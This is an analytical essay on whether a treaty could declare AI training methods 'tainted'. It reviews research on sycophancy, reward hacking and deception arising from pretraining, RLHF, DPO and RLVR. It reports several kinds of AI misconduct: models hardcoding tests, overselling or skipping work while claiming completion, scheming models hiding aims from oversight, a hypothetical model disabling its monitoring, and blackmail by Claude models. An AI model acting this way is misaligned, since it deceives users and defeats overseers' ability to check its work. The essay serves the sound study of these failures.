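# Baseline misalignment and the threshold for declaring an AI training method tainted

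## What it would mean to declare a training method tainted

A taint designation is a finding, under an international agreement on artificial intelligence, that a training method produces misaligned models and that the parties must therefore halt or restrict it. A one-sentence clause could require parties to halt any training method shown to produce a misaligned model. "Training method" here means everything that goes into training a model, including its data, reward signals, training environments, learning algorithm and the safeguards that developers build in. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a system "misaligned" if its behavior diverges from what its developers or users intended.

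Under that definition, the clause would apply very broadly. The primer's mildest example is a chatbot that tells someone to walk to a car wash to avoid traffic. More serious examples include models that exploit loopholes, conceal information or break one instruction to satisfy another. The most serious is a model with a durable aim incompatible with human control, which, according to the primer, no study has yet demonstrated in a deployed frontier model. Governments would presumably sign such a clause because of this last case, but nearly everything inspectors could observe would be milder.

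A taint clause is a blacklist of training methods. Some proposals take the opposite approach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would limit medium-scale training to approved methods. CSIS wants the United States to prepare to require safer training methods for its most powerful systems, if such methods prove effective.

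### Why aim at the method

Declaring a training method tainted goes further than withdrawing a single model, because a developer who uses the same method again will probably get a similar model. Another reason to target the method is that the misbehavior people can see may be a symptom of a process that also produces misbehavior nobody sees.

Ryan Greenblatt makes this case in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. When he used two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on hard tasks, they oversold their work, skipped parts of it and sometimes cheated without flagging it. He suspects that training rewarded these habits, because a model can fool the human or automated grader when work is hard to check. Developers notice the bad behavior in deployment and favor training processes whose models behave better there. A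 process can pass this selection because its models no longer game their training, or because they still game it but keep the habit out of ordinary use. A scheming model, one that hides its aims to gain power later, would pass easily, since high training scores and good behavior in deployment both serve its purpose.

Greenblatt attributes the current behavior to a jumble of learned heuristics rather than to scheming, coherent bad goals, or deliberate sabotage. He also notes that models other than schemers would pass the selection. The proposed mechanism leading from visible to hidden misbehavior is therefore still a hypothesis, and the observations behind it come largely from one researcher who uses the models in unusually demanding ways.

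Testing does not easily settle the matter. OpenAI points out that training against scheming may remove the tendency or teach the model to hide it better, and that the two outcomes look the same from outside.

Anthropic also reasons from method to model, and reaches a reassuring conclusion. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), written for its model Claude Mythos Preview, argues that earlier Claude models lacked the skill to hide coherent bad goals across an enormous volume of use. If they had held such goals, the argument goes, someone would have seen warning signs. Nobody did, so the company's pipeline probably tends to produce models without such goals. Anthropic gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in capability was larger than in previous releases, and the argument does weaken as models get better at concealment. Still, Greenblatt's and Anthropic's arguments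 rest on the same premise as the taint clause, that what is true of one model is evidence about the next model from the same process.

### The ordinary pipeline and its faults

Most current assistants are trained in a broadly similar sequence of stages, starting with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to imitate a vast body of text. When the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the strengths of the connections inside the network, to improve its performance (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). The text includes examples of people cheating, deceiving and overstating what they know, and the network learns those patterns along with the rest.

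Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers show the model instructions paired with good responses, and it learns to answer in that form.

The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual steps. The fine-tuned model generates several responses to the same prompt, and people rank or compare them. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. They then train the assistant to score well with the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version of itself.

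Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check, instead of a learned judge to score the model's attempts at a task. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of these methods, describes the model as getting form from fine-tuning, taste from preferences and judgment from the program.

Models trained in this ordinary way misbehave, at rates that vary with the model and the task. This background misbehavior is called baseline misalignment, and much of it falls into three kinds.

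Sycophancy is sacrificing accuracy to agree with or flatter a user. For example, a user shares a business plan with an arithmetic error that wipes out the profit, and the model calls the plan impressive.

Reward hacking is earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a programmer asks for a function that sorts dates and supplies four test cases, and the model writes code that recognizes those four inputs and returns the expected answers. Anthropic lists this trick, test hardcoding, among the behaviors a model might learn during reinforcement learning and then repeat for real users. A score can diverge from its purpose in small-scale training too. Verma, working with one or a few graphics processors, describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 training steps while accuracy fell.

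Deception is output that misleads a user or overseer even though the model has information showing it to be false. For example, an assistant told to check two hundred invoices might check sixty and report that all two hundred are fine. Greenblatt describes similar behavior in Opus 4.5. On large, loosely specified tasks, it would skip the trickier parts and say the job was finished, but when he asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically told him right away that it had not.

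Where such faults begin matters to anyone who wants to halt the training recipe. Some leave traces in the data from the later stages, because training rewarded the behavior itself or a narrower fault that then spread. Anthropic also lists faults that leave no such traces. A habit may survive from pretraining, which is how the company explains blackmail by Claude models. A model may also generalize badly from examples that each look harmless, or deliberately produce harmless-looking data.

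If the fault is in a single practice environment, the developer can delete that environment and say the method is now different. This would happen constantly. Anthropic screens its environments before training, and for Mythos Preview it found and fixed many problems but missed others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process in which developers update preference data, reward models and safety policies. A treaty body would have to decide how much of a method must change before a designation lapses, and the one-sentence clause provides no standard for deciding this.

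### When a false output counts as deception

A checker can confirm sycophancy by comparing the praise with the business plan, and reward hacking by comparing the score with the task. Deception seems to involve what the model knows, or even what it wants, and researchers disagree about this.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) summarizes an older debate among philosophers about what counts as deception. The traditional definition is causing someone to believe something false. That includes honest mistakes, so some philosophers also require intent. Others hold that someone can deceive without believing their own statement is false, and that omissions can matter.

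*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses two coins to show why intent is hard to infer from output. One coin decides whether a system will trade on insider information, and the other decides whether it will admit this to the user. The coins fall independently, and nothing in the mechanism depends on the user's beliefs, yet in a quarter of the runs the system trades and does not admit it, which looks like a cover-up. Shkolnikov proposes comparing how strongly a model favors denying a trade that took place, which protects its gains, with how strongly it favors confessing to a trade that never happened, which gains it nothing. If the model favors the falsehood only when it benefits, that is evidence that the advantage of misleading someone contributes to the output.

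Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve the term "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief to accomplish something. They adapt a scale from the study of animals. A stick insect deceives by its shape. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without any notion of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs to affect an opponent's beliefs. One can test whether the dog is more like the poker player by watching what it does when its owner is plainly skeptical. Experimenters can similarly vary a model's prompt, but Smith and colleagues conclude that the field still lacks the confidently labeled examples it needs. Many experiments place the model in a fictional scenario, where it is unclear whether the model is deceiving anyone or playing a deceitful character on request. *Lessons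 from a Chimp* (2025) is harsher, finding that many claims about scheming rely on anecdotes and comparing the field to the ape-language research of the 1960s and 1970s, though it does not deny that future models might scheme.

An agreement could avoid the question of intent by testing only for knowing falsehoods, as *Telling FIBS* (2026) does. These are cases where a model asserts something it believes to be false, for whatever reason. An inspector could sometimes identify one from the transcript alone, for example if the log of sixty invoices appeared in the conversation before the claim of two hundred. However, this narrower test misses true but misleading statements, which probably account for much of the overselling that Greenblatt complains of. Belief is also hard to determine. Smith and colleagues found that a prompt can seem to change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts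 its own earlier answer may not be lying.

The definition of deception used above depends on what information the model had, not on its purposes, so it would count some of Shkolnikov's coin flips as deception. That may be tolerable for a treaty, since a user misled by chance is still misled, but the number of deceptive outputs would then be a poor measure of how many models set out to deceive.

### If-then commitments

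The taint clause takes the form of an if-then commitment, which requires a stated measure if a stated sign appears. Holden Karnofsky explained such commitments in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. In his version, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or further development if necessary until they are in place.

In his worked example, the tripwire is a model's ability to coach a novice through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. A developer whose model has this ability may deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights. The ideal test would give novices basic equipment and the model, then compare them with a control group that has no model. Since nobody can run that experiment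 with real weapons, evaluators use harmless substitutes or simple question-and-answer tests. These are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to succeed at it.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six capabilities as triggers: helping novices make weapons of mass destruction, helping state programs do so, cheap mass persuasion, state-level cyber operations, rapid discovery of software vulnerabilities, and automated AI research. It discusses misaligned power-seeking under safeguards, as something developers should have a plan to prevent or detect, rather than as a trigger.

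Making misbehavior the "if" condition changes how the arrangement works. Karnofsky's version appeals partly because it suits people who disagree about timing. Those who expect a dangerous capability soon get protection soon, while those who think it is distant expect to do little beyond testing. This depends on a tripwire that nobody has yet crossed. When he wrote, Karnofsky judged that even the best models were not close to the weapons tripwire. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help novices with such weapons. If the tripwire were sycophancy or reward hacking, every party would already have crossed it on the day it signed.

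Easy tests also can't rule out misbehavior the way they can rule out a dangerous capability. A model that cannot answer questions about biology will not make a good weapons adviser, but a model that behaves well on easy tasks may still cheat on hard ones, where Greenblatt mostly saw the problem. Karnofsky himself thought if-then commitments were a poor fit for risks that build up over many small incidents, and much everyday misbehavior is of that kind.

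### Three rules for the trigger

A drafter who still wants misbehavior to trigger a taint designation has to specify how much is enough, or how serious it must be. Under a zero-tolerance rule, one confirmed instance is enough. Under a relative threshold, a method is designated as tainted if its rate of misbehavior is, say, more than three times that of a reference method. Under a severity-based threshold, the designation depends on how serious the act was, regardless of frequency, so a single attempt to disable oversight could count while ten thousand flattering replies would not.

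Some invented cases show how far apart the rules are. Method A is the reference.

| Method | What its models do in testing | Zero-tolerance | Relative (3×) | Severity-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hardcode tests in 2% of coding tasks | Tainted | Not tainted | Not tainted |
| B | Hardcode tests in 8% of coding tasks | Tainted | Tainted | Not tainted |
| C | Hardcode tests in 2% of coding tasks; one model once disables the monitoring of its work | Tainted | Not tainted | Tainted |

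The zero-tolerance rule would halt every method, including the ordinary one. The relative and severity-based thresholds disagree about B and C, and it is not obvious which method is more dangerous. A further method, D, might produce models that hardcode tests in only 1% of tasks because they have learned to recognize when someone is checking. D would look safer than ordinary training under a relative threshold and no worse under a severity-based one, yet it is the kind of case that best justifies targeting methods at all. Any taint clause has to address which rule, if any, would separate methods like D from ordinary training.

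## Theory: why training on imperfect rewards produces misbehavior

Nobody can write down everything people want from an assistant's answer, so developers train on a score they can compute, such as one from a reward model in RLHF or a checking program in RLVR. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, even when the score is wrong.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between an answer's true value and its score the proxy gap. It attributes the gap to compression, since a single number cannot record all the qualities of a good answer, such as truth, safety and a suitable tone. A valid proof and a fabricated one may therefore get the same score, and if the fabricated one is easier to produce, training tends to favor it.

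Rewards are imperfect in different ways depending on their source. Human raters often take length as a sign of thoroughness, so RLHF can teach a model to pad its answers. When another AI model does the rating, flaws it fails to notice go unpenalized. A program that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

The survey connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, the reward model's score and the quality of the answers usually rise together. Later, the model produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from, and the score can keep rising while quality falls.

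In their survey, Wang and colleagues sort the resulting hacks by what the model exploits. In the mildest, it exploits surface features such as length or flattery. In others, it fabricates reasoning or exploits a judge's known biases. In the most serious, it interferes with the testing environment, as when a coding agent rewrites the tests it is supposed to pass. The survey attributes padded answers and rewritten tests to the same basic cause, though a treaty's drafters would presumably worry far more about the rewritten tests.

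### The formula and a worked case

If RLHF perfectly balanced the reward against the penalty for drifting from the reference model, the result would follow a standard formula:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / beta)

Beta is the weight of the penalty, so a low beta lets the model move further toward high-reward answers. The formula uses ∝ ("proportional to") because the probabilities have to be rescaled to add up to 1. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the formula and notes that it covers both RLHF and RLVR, which differ only in where the reward comes from. Practical algorithms only approximate the formula.

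In the earlier example of a business plan with an arithmetic error, suppose the starting model praises the plan 20% of the time and points out the error 80% of the time. The odds of praise are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Suppose also that the reward model scores praise 0.3 higher than correction, and that beta is 0.2. Training multiplies the odds by exp(0.3/0.2), about 4.48, which raises them to about 1.12. The trained model therefore praises the plan about 53% of the time.

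Changing one number at a time shows what the result depends on.

| Starting probability of praise | Reward advantage of praise | Beta | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 53% |
| 20% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 83% |
| 20% | 0.15 | 0.2 | 35% |
| 20% | −0.3 | 0.2 | 5% |
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 4% |

Even a rare answer can become dominant if the penalty is weak enough. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, one of them a hack with a starting probability of 2%. The hack has the highest reward of the three, so hard optimization shifts probability toward it. Yet the reward looks sound when judged on the starting model's answers, because reward and quality are positively correlated across them.

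### When training increases agreement with false beliefs

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same formula to work out when RLHF makes a model more sycophantic. (Their beta is the inverse of the one used here.) They consider prompts in which the user signals a false belief, and in the main case they sort answers by whether the answer endorses that belief. They first take the reward as given and assume training reaches the exact optimum.

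Each answer then has a multiplier, exp(reward / beta). Agreement rises if and only if the agreeing answers have a higher average multiplier than the correcting answers, with each answer weighted by how often the starting model gives it. The size of the change also depends on how often the starting model agrees with the false belief, since a model that almost never does has little agreement to amplify.

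When optimization is weak, the condition for agreement to rise is simply that agreeing answers earn more reward on average. Strong optimization can reverse this because the exponential gives great weight to rare high scores. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1, while corrections earn 10 one time in twenty and 0 otherwise. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.5, so weak optimization increases it. Strong optimization favors the few corrections that earn 10, so agreement falls.

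A reward advantage for agreement can come from raters' preferences. Developers commonly fit reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference between two answers' rewards into the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparison data and a reward model flexible enough to fit it. Under these assumptions, if raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one.

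In the worked case, a reward advantage of 0.3 corresponds to raters choosing praise over correction about 57% of the time. This fairly slight preference is enough to raise the model's rate of praise from 20% to 53%. However, a majority preference for agreement does not guarantee it a higher reward, because a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins.

Raters might prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason matters much, the bias should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. If they are right, two developers using the same algorithm could get quite different amounts of sycophancy because they recruit raters differently.

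Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that endorse a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop agreement from rising above its starting rate, and they prove that, of all models meeting this condition, the resulting model is the closest to the ordinary RLHF result. In the worked case, the penalty is 0.3 and praise returns to 20%. The correction removes the amplification but leaves the sycophancy that was already there. It also needs a reliable way to detect agreement during training, and a faulty detector would give the model something new to exploit. They did not train a model with the correction.

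They tested whether real reward models favor agreement. They took factual questions that included a misleading hint or challenge from the user, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored the answers with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a separate model produce several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell where it favored correction. Some of the gap in scores may reflect style, because the agreeing and correcting answers were generated with different instructions. Still, the change in sycophancy with more candidates is good evidence that the reward's bias determines the direction of the change, which was toward correction on most of these prompts.

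### Automatically scored tasks

In RLVR the reward is often 1 if the program accepts an answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model starts out solving a coding task properly 10% of the time, hardcoding the tests 2% of the time and failing the rest of the time. The program accepts both proper and hardcoded solutions, so the formula multiplies both rates by the same factor. With beta at 0.2, proper solutions rise to about 79% of attempts and hardcoded ones to about 16%.

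In this result, the model hacks eight times as often as before, but hacks still make up one in six accepted answers. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) therefore describes ideal RLVR as a filter that lets more accepted answers through without changing the mix. Anyone who sets a limit on hacking would have to say whether it applies to the share of hacks among all answers or among accepted ones.

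Real training differs from the filter because a model uses the same weights for every task, so what it learns on one task affects the others. Li and colleagues studied this with a tiny network that learned single-digit multiplication. For each of 64 problems, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the checker's error rate fixed.

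Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training cut this to 2.5%, because it penalized that answer on the other 63 problems. When all 64 problems had the same accepted wrong answer, the average ended at 16%, though the runs varied widely and half finished below the starting level. With a larger learning rate, the percentage of wrong answers among those accepted rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 points. The network is far smaller than any commercial model, but the experiment shows that training can reduce hacking or greatly increase it at the same checker error rate, so the error rate alone is not enough to predict the outcome.

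Some checker errors are fairly easy to correct for. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats them as random noise. If developers know how often the checker wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers, they can adjust the reward so that it is right on average. Hardcoding is harder to correct for because the same trick passes every time, so the errors aren't random.

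*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes such systematic errors, assuming the checker never rejects a correct answer. It shows when the reward rises while correctness falls. For example, if the share of answers the checker accepts rises from 50% to 60%, and the share of accepted answers that are hacks rises from 10% to 30%, the reward improves but correct answers fall from 45% to 42% of the total. Hacking can also reinforce itself, because the more hacks there are among the accepted answers, the more they contribute to the next update.

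Moya and colleagues also prove that the checker's own record cannot show whether any accepted answers are hacks. If the checker accepts the same answers in a case where all of them are correct and a case where some are hacks, training proceeds identically and leaves identical logs. Telling the cases apart requires further information about which answers are correct, which they get by auditing a sample of accepted answers. In their experiments, a correction based on these audits reduced hacks and increased correct answers. For an inspector enforcing a taint clause, a developer's reward curves would therefore be weak evidence of good behavior unless someone had also audited the answers.

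### How far the theory goes

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) makes the strongest claim that misbehavior is unavoidable. Wang and Huang model a system that divides limited effort among many qualities, only some of which the evaluation measures. Under their assumptions, the system always puts too little effort into the unmeasured qualities, whatever the training method. They expect the problem to grow as models gain tools, because the number of possible interactions between tools grows much faster than the number of tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950.

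If this is right, every method trained on a limited evaluation produces some distortion. But the distortion is a shortfall from ideal effort, which could be tiny, and could mean wordy answers rather than deception. The model also assumes that each quality takes separate effort, whereas code that passes a good test is more likely to be right in ways the test did not check. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly notes that "compression is not, by itself, proof that hacking must occur," since a single score can rank the answers to a particular task perfectly.

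In 2022, Skalse and colleagues defined a reward as hackable if some change in behavior would raise the reward while lowering true performance. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) explains, they proved that essentially every imperfect reward is hackable when the range of possible behaviors is large enough. This older theorem has similar limits, because it shows that such a change exists but not that training will find it.

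Training on imperfect rewards doesn't always produce misbehavior. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that overrating an answer has almost no effect over a limited period of training if the model hardly ever gives that answer. The formula for perfect training would still multiply such an answer's probability, but real training may stop long before that matters. The paper also finds that some errors help. For instance, scoring a mediocre answer too low can keep the model from settling on it.

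Developers can also reduce the bias in the reward. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions that each could answer correctly, but with a wrong suggestion from the user added. The reward models favored the wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. The oldest model had the highest rate, but one of the newer ones reached 58%. Developers can also overcorrect. Some newer reward models, trained not to favor long answers, now penalize them.

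Writing the desired behavior into the instructions may not be enough either. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward to the preferences of an AI judge following written principles against sycophancy, and the reward still favored sycophancy. The reward gave sycophancy its own visible weight, so the researchers could increase the penalty on it, which substantially reduced the bias.

So the theory predicts pressure toward misbehavior wherever the reward favors it, but doesn't set a minimum rate of misbehavior for every method. It also doesn't explain how a habit learned on one task spreads to other kinds of misbehavior. Inoculation prompting, which tells a model during training that a hack is permitted, is meant to prevent that spread. Even for a single habit, it is hard to tell from the rate in a finished model which part of the training method produced it. In the worked case,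 the same reward and beta produce 53% praise in one model and 4% in another, only because the first flattered users more before RLHF began.

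## Experiments comparing models before and after ordinary training

The theory predicts misbehavior only where the reward favors it, so experiments are needed to determine whether nearly every training method produces some. The most useful experiments test checkpoints, which are saved copies of one model, from before and after a stage of training. Few developers publish these checkpoints, so most of the evidence comes from small open models. Most of it concerns sycophancy.

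The claim could mean that nearly every training method produces models that sometimes misbehave, or that nearly every method makes models misbehave more often. A zero-tolerance rule depends only on whether the finished model ever misbehaves, but blaming a particular stage of training requires showing that the stage made the model's behavior worse.

### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

A base model has only been pretrained, so it has no earlier version worth testing, and researchers can only measure how it behaves. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each main stage of training. In one test, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions on politics, philosophy or language research the model supports. The base models sided with the user 71–72% of the time,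 where 50% would be neutral. After supervised fine-tuning, the figure was 80–92%, although most of the rise in SmolLM3 came from an extra training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.

A second test scores open-ended advice on whether it validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance and accepts the user's framing. Average scores rose from 41–53% in the base models to 75–84% after fine-tuning. Some of this increase may be ordinary politeness, since a model that acknowledges someone's feelings before giving good advice also scores higher on validation.

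In the third test, the model answered a mathematical or medical question correctly, and the user then argued against the answer with increasingly elaborate rebuttals. This time the result was reversed, with the base models abandoning 59–78% of their correct answers and the fine-tuned models abandoning 51–61%.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for pushback. Models answered multiple-choice questions, and the user replied only, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their correct answers. Every model with further training gave them up more often than its base did, and the released models gave up more than half of the answers they had held least firmly. Yang and colleagues instead had base models write free-form replies to new arguments and used an AI judge to grade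 them. Base models often write malformed replies. The multiple-choice test needs no judge, but it records only a single letter. It is probably the better evidence that later training teaches models to give in to a bare objection.

Yao and colleagues also placed a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question. Every base model shifted toward the claimed answer, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training largely preserved this ranking of sources. But a sentence that mentioned option B without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's claim, which means that much of the shift is not deference.

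Their measurements also show that a model can switch answers less often after training even if users' claims influence it just as much. A model switches only if the user's claim shifts the log-odds by more than its original answer's lead. Suppose a claim shifts the log-odds by 2 both before and after training, while the right answer's lead grows from 1 to 4. Only the earlier model switches, though the claim influenced both equally. In these models, later training multiplied the typical lead by between two and twenty.

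### RLHF and indifference to truth

Researchers have usually blamed sycophancy on training from human preferences. Much of the case for this comes from Sharma and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They found that people rating answers in an Anthropic dataset tended to prefer those that matched the user's beliefs (cited in Hryszko, *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, 2026), and that optimizing Claude 2 more strongly against a preference model increased some forms of sycophancy (cited in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). Wen and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that RLHF made models better at convincing hurried evaluators that their answers were right, without making the answers right more often.

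Checkpoint studies have since shown that much of the sycophancy is present before preference training. In the three model families that Yang and colleagues tested, the fine-tuned models were on average about as sycophantic as the final ones.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a broader fault. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. To measure this in a model, they compare what it believes with what it claims. They estimate belief by asking a multiple-choice question and reading off the probability the model gives to a statement being true. They then record whether the model asserts that statement to a user. The resulting score is

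Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the beliefs and the yes-or-no claims. An index near 0 means that the claims closely follow the beliefs, and an index near 1 means that the two are unrelated. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score near 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs. The sign of r distinguishes it from an honest model.

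For example, suppose an assistant is selling four phones and gives the probabilities that they support 5G as 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it tells the customer that only the first two support 5G, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it says that the third does too, r falls to 0.65 and the index rises to 0.35.

The main experiment used a simulated shop with 1,200 scenarios, in which the shopper saw only prices and had to ask the assistant about everything else. Liang and colleagues varied whether the assistant's information about the cheapest product in each scenario showed that it had the feature the shopper wanted, showed that it lacked the feature, or showed neither. They tested Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded the user's immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b said the product had the feature.

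| What the assistant's information showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Only the claims about products that lack the feature clearly fit the earlier definition of deception, because the assistant had information showing that those claims were false. When it had no information, its claims were unsupported.

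The Bullshit Index rose by about 0.29. The multiple-choice answers suggested that the model had mainly stopped reporting the facts and had not become much more confused about them. The share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

Liang and colleagues also had an AI judge look for four kinds of misleading language. Empty rhetoric is fluent text with no substance. Weasel words are vague phrases such as "many experts say." Unverified claims lack evidence. Paltering uses true statements to mislead, as when a seller mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risk. In the shop, all four became more common after RLHF, with paltering rising by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%. The estimated harm of paltering to the shopper's decision also nearly doubled. These labels are less reliable than the figures for false product claims, because people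 asked to apply them agreed little with each other.

The effect was much smaller on other tests. The four kinds of language rose by 8–10% on a set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, and by 4–10% on political questions. The reward was also cruder than a careful developer would choose. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that RLHF can produce a great deal of deception when it rewards only immediate satisfaction, but weaker evidence of how much a typical commercial model acquires.

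Later training can also reduce misbehavior. Llama-3.3-70B uses the same base model as Llama-3.1-70B, but Meta updated the later stages of training. According to *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), the rate of sycophancy fell roughly tenfold.

### Direct preference optimization and learning from other models

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is an alternative to RLHF that doesn't use a reward model. Developers collect pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, and train the assistant to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

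Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough experiment, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They took 1,000 factual questions that all their models answered correctly, challenged each answer with 11 different messages, such as "I think you are wrong. Correct yourself," and measured how often the model switched to a wrong answer. In OLMo 3, DPO raised this rate from 12% to 32%.

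Blank and colleagues traced most of the rise in sycophancy to how the developers had built the data. In half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, the rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the tiny one on the same test. Training on these pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that the tiny model's answers became the chosen ones, the rate dropped to 0.6%. Developers wouldn't want the swapped dataset, since it trains the assistant to write like the weaker model, but the swap shows that the direction of the preference caused the change.

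DPO rewards whatever separates the chosen writer's answers from the rejected writer's, which suggests that a student's sycophancy should depend on the ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates. Blank and colleagues tested this by training 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio explained about three quarters of the variation in the students' sycophancy rates.

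A treaty inspector who read the training data for signs of flattery would have passed it, because it contained no clear examples of a model giving in to a user's challenge. In pairs where exactly one answer endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 examples that a detection method ranked as most responsible for sycophancy did not reduce it.

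In Tülu 3, DPO instead reduced sycophancy. Blank and colleagues found that the rate of giving in to challenges fell slightly, Yang and colleagues found that it fell from 51% to 45%, and Yao and colleagues also found a decrease. Tülu 3's developers had drawn answers from a large pool of models and used an AI judge to pick the better ones. When Blank and colleagues rebuilt the data using answers written by the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled. DPO can therefore raise or lower sycophancy depending on which models wrote the examples, so a designation that named only "DPO" would not identify the cause.

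The size of the effect also depends on the test. Blank and colleagues measured a 20-point rise from DPO for OLMo 3, while Yang and colleagues measured a 3-point rise with their rebuttals. Yang and colleagues tested three models on three tests and found that preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4 points on average. By contrast, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* reports that Mistral-7B became 3.6 times as sycophantic when DPO turned it into Zephyr-7B.

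The same work is also relevant to distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger model's output, in the simplest case by imitating its answers. Blank and colleagues came close to this when they fine-tuned OLMo 3 on the chosen answers alone, all written by other models. Sycophancy rose, but by less than half as much as with DPO. They designed this run as a control for DPO, so it provides little evidence about distillation on the scale that companies practice it.

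Distillation also complicates the other comparisons. Yang and colleagues point out that commercial models generated much of the fine-tuning data in the open recipes. Those models had already gone through preference training, so some of the sycophancy that appears during supervised fine-tuning may come from another company's RLHF.

### AI feedback and automatically scored tasks

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) examines training in which an AI judge replaces human raters. It reports that reward rose while accuracy fell, as Goodhart's law predicts. Accuracy held up better when the model had to win a debate in front of the judge, because its opponent could point out errors.

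Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a short constitution whose rules include being honest and never gaming an evaluation. The early stages, which used documents and example answers, reduced lying on the MASK benchmark. Lying then returned to about its original rate after reinforcement learning in which a Claude model judged whether answers followed the constitution. On one test of reward hacking, the finished models cheated less than the original. Neither of these works compares AI feedback with human feedback on the same model, so it remains unclear whether changing the judge makes misbehavior more or less common.

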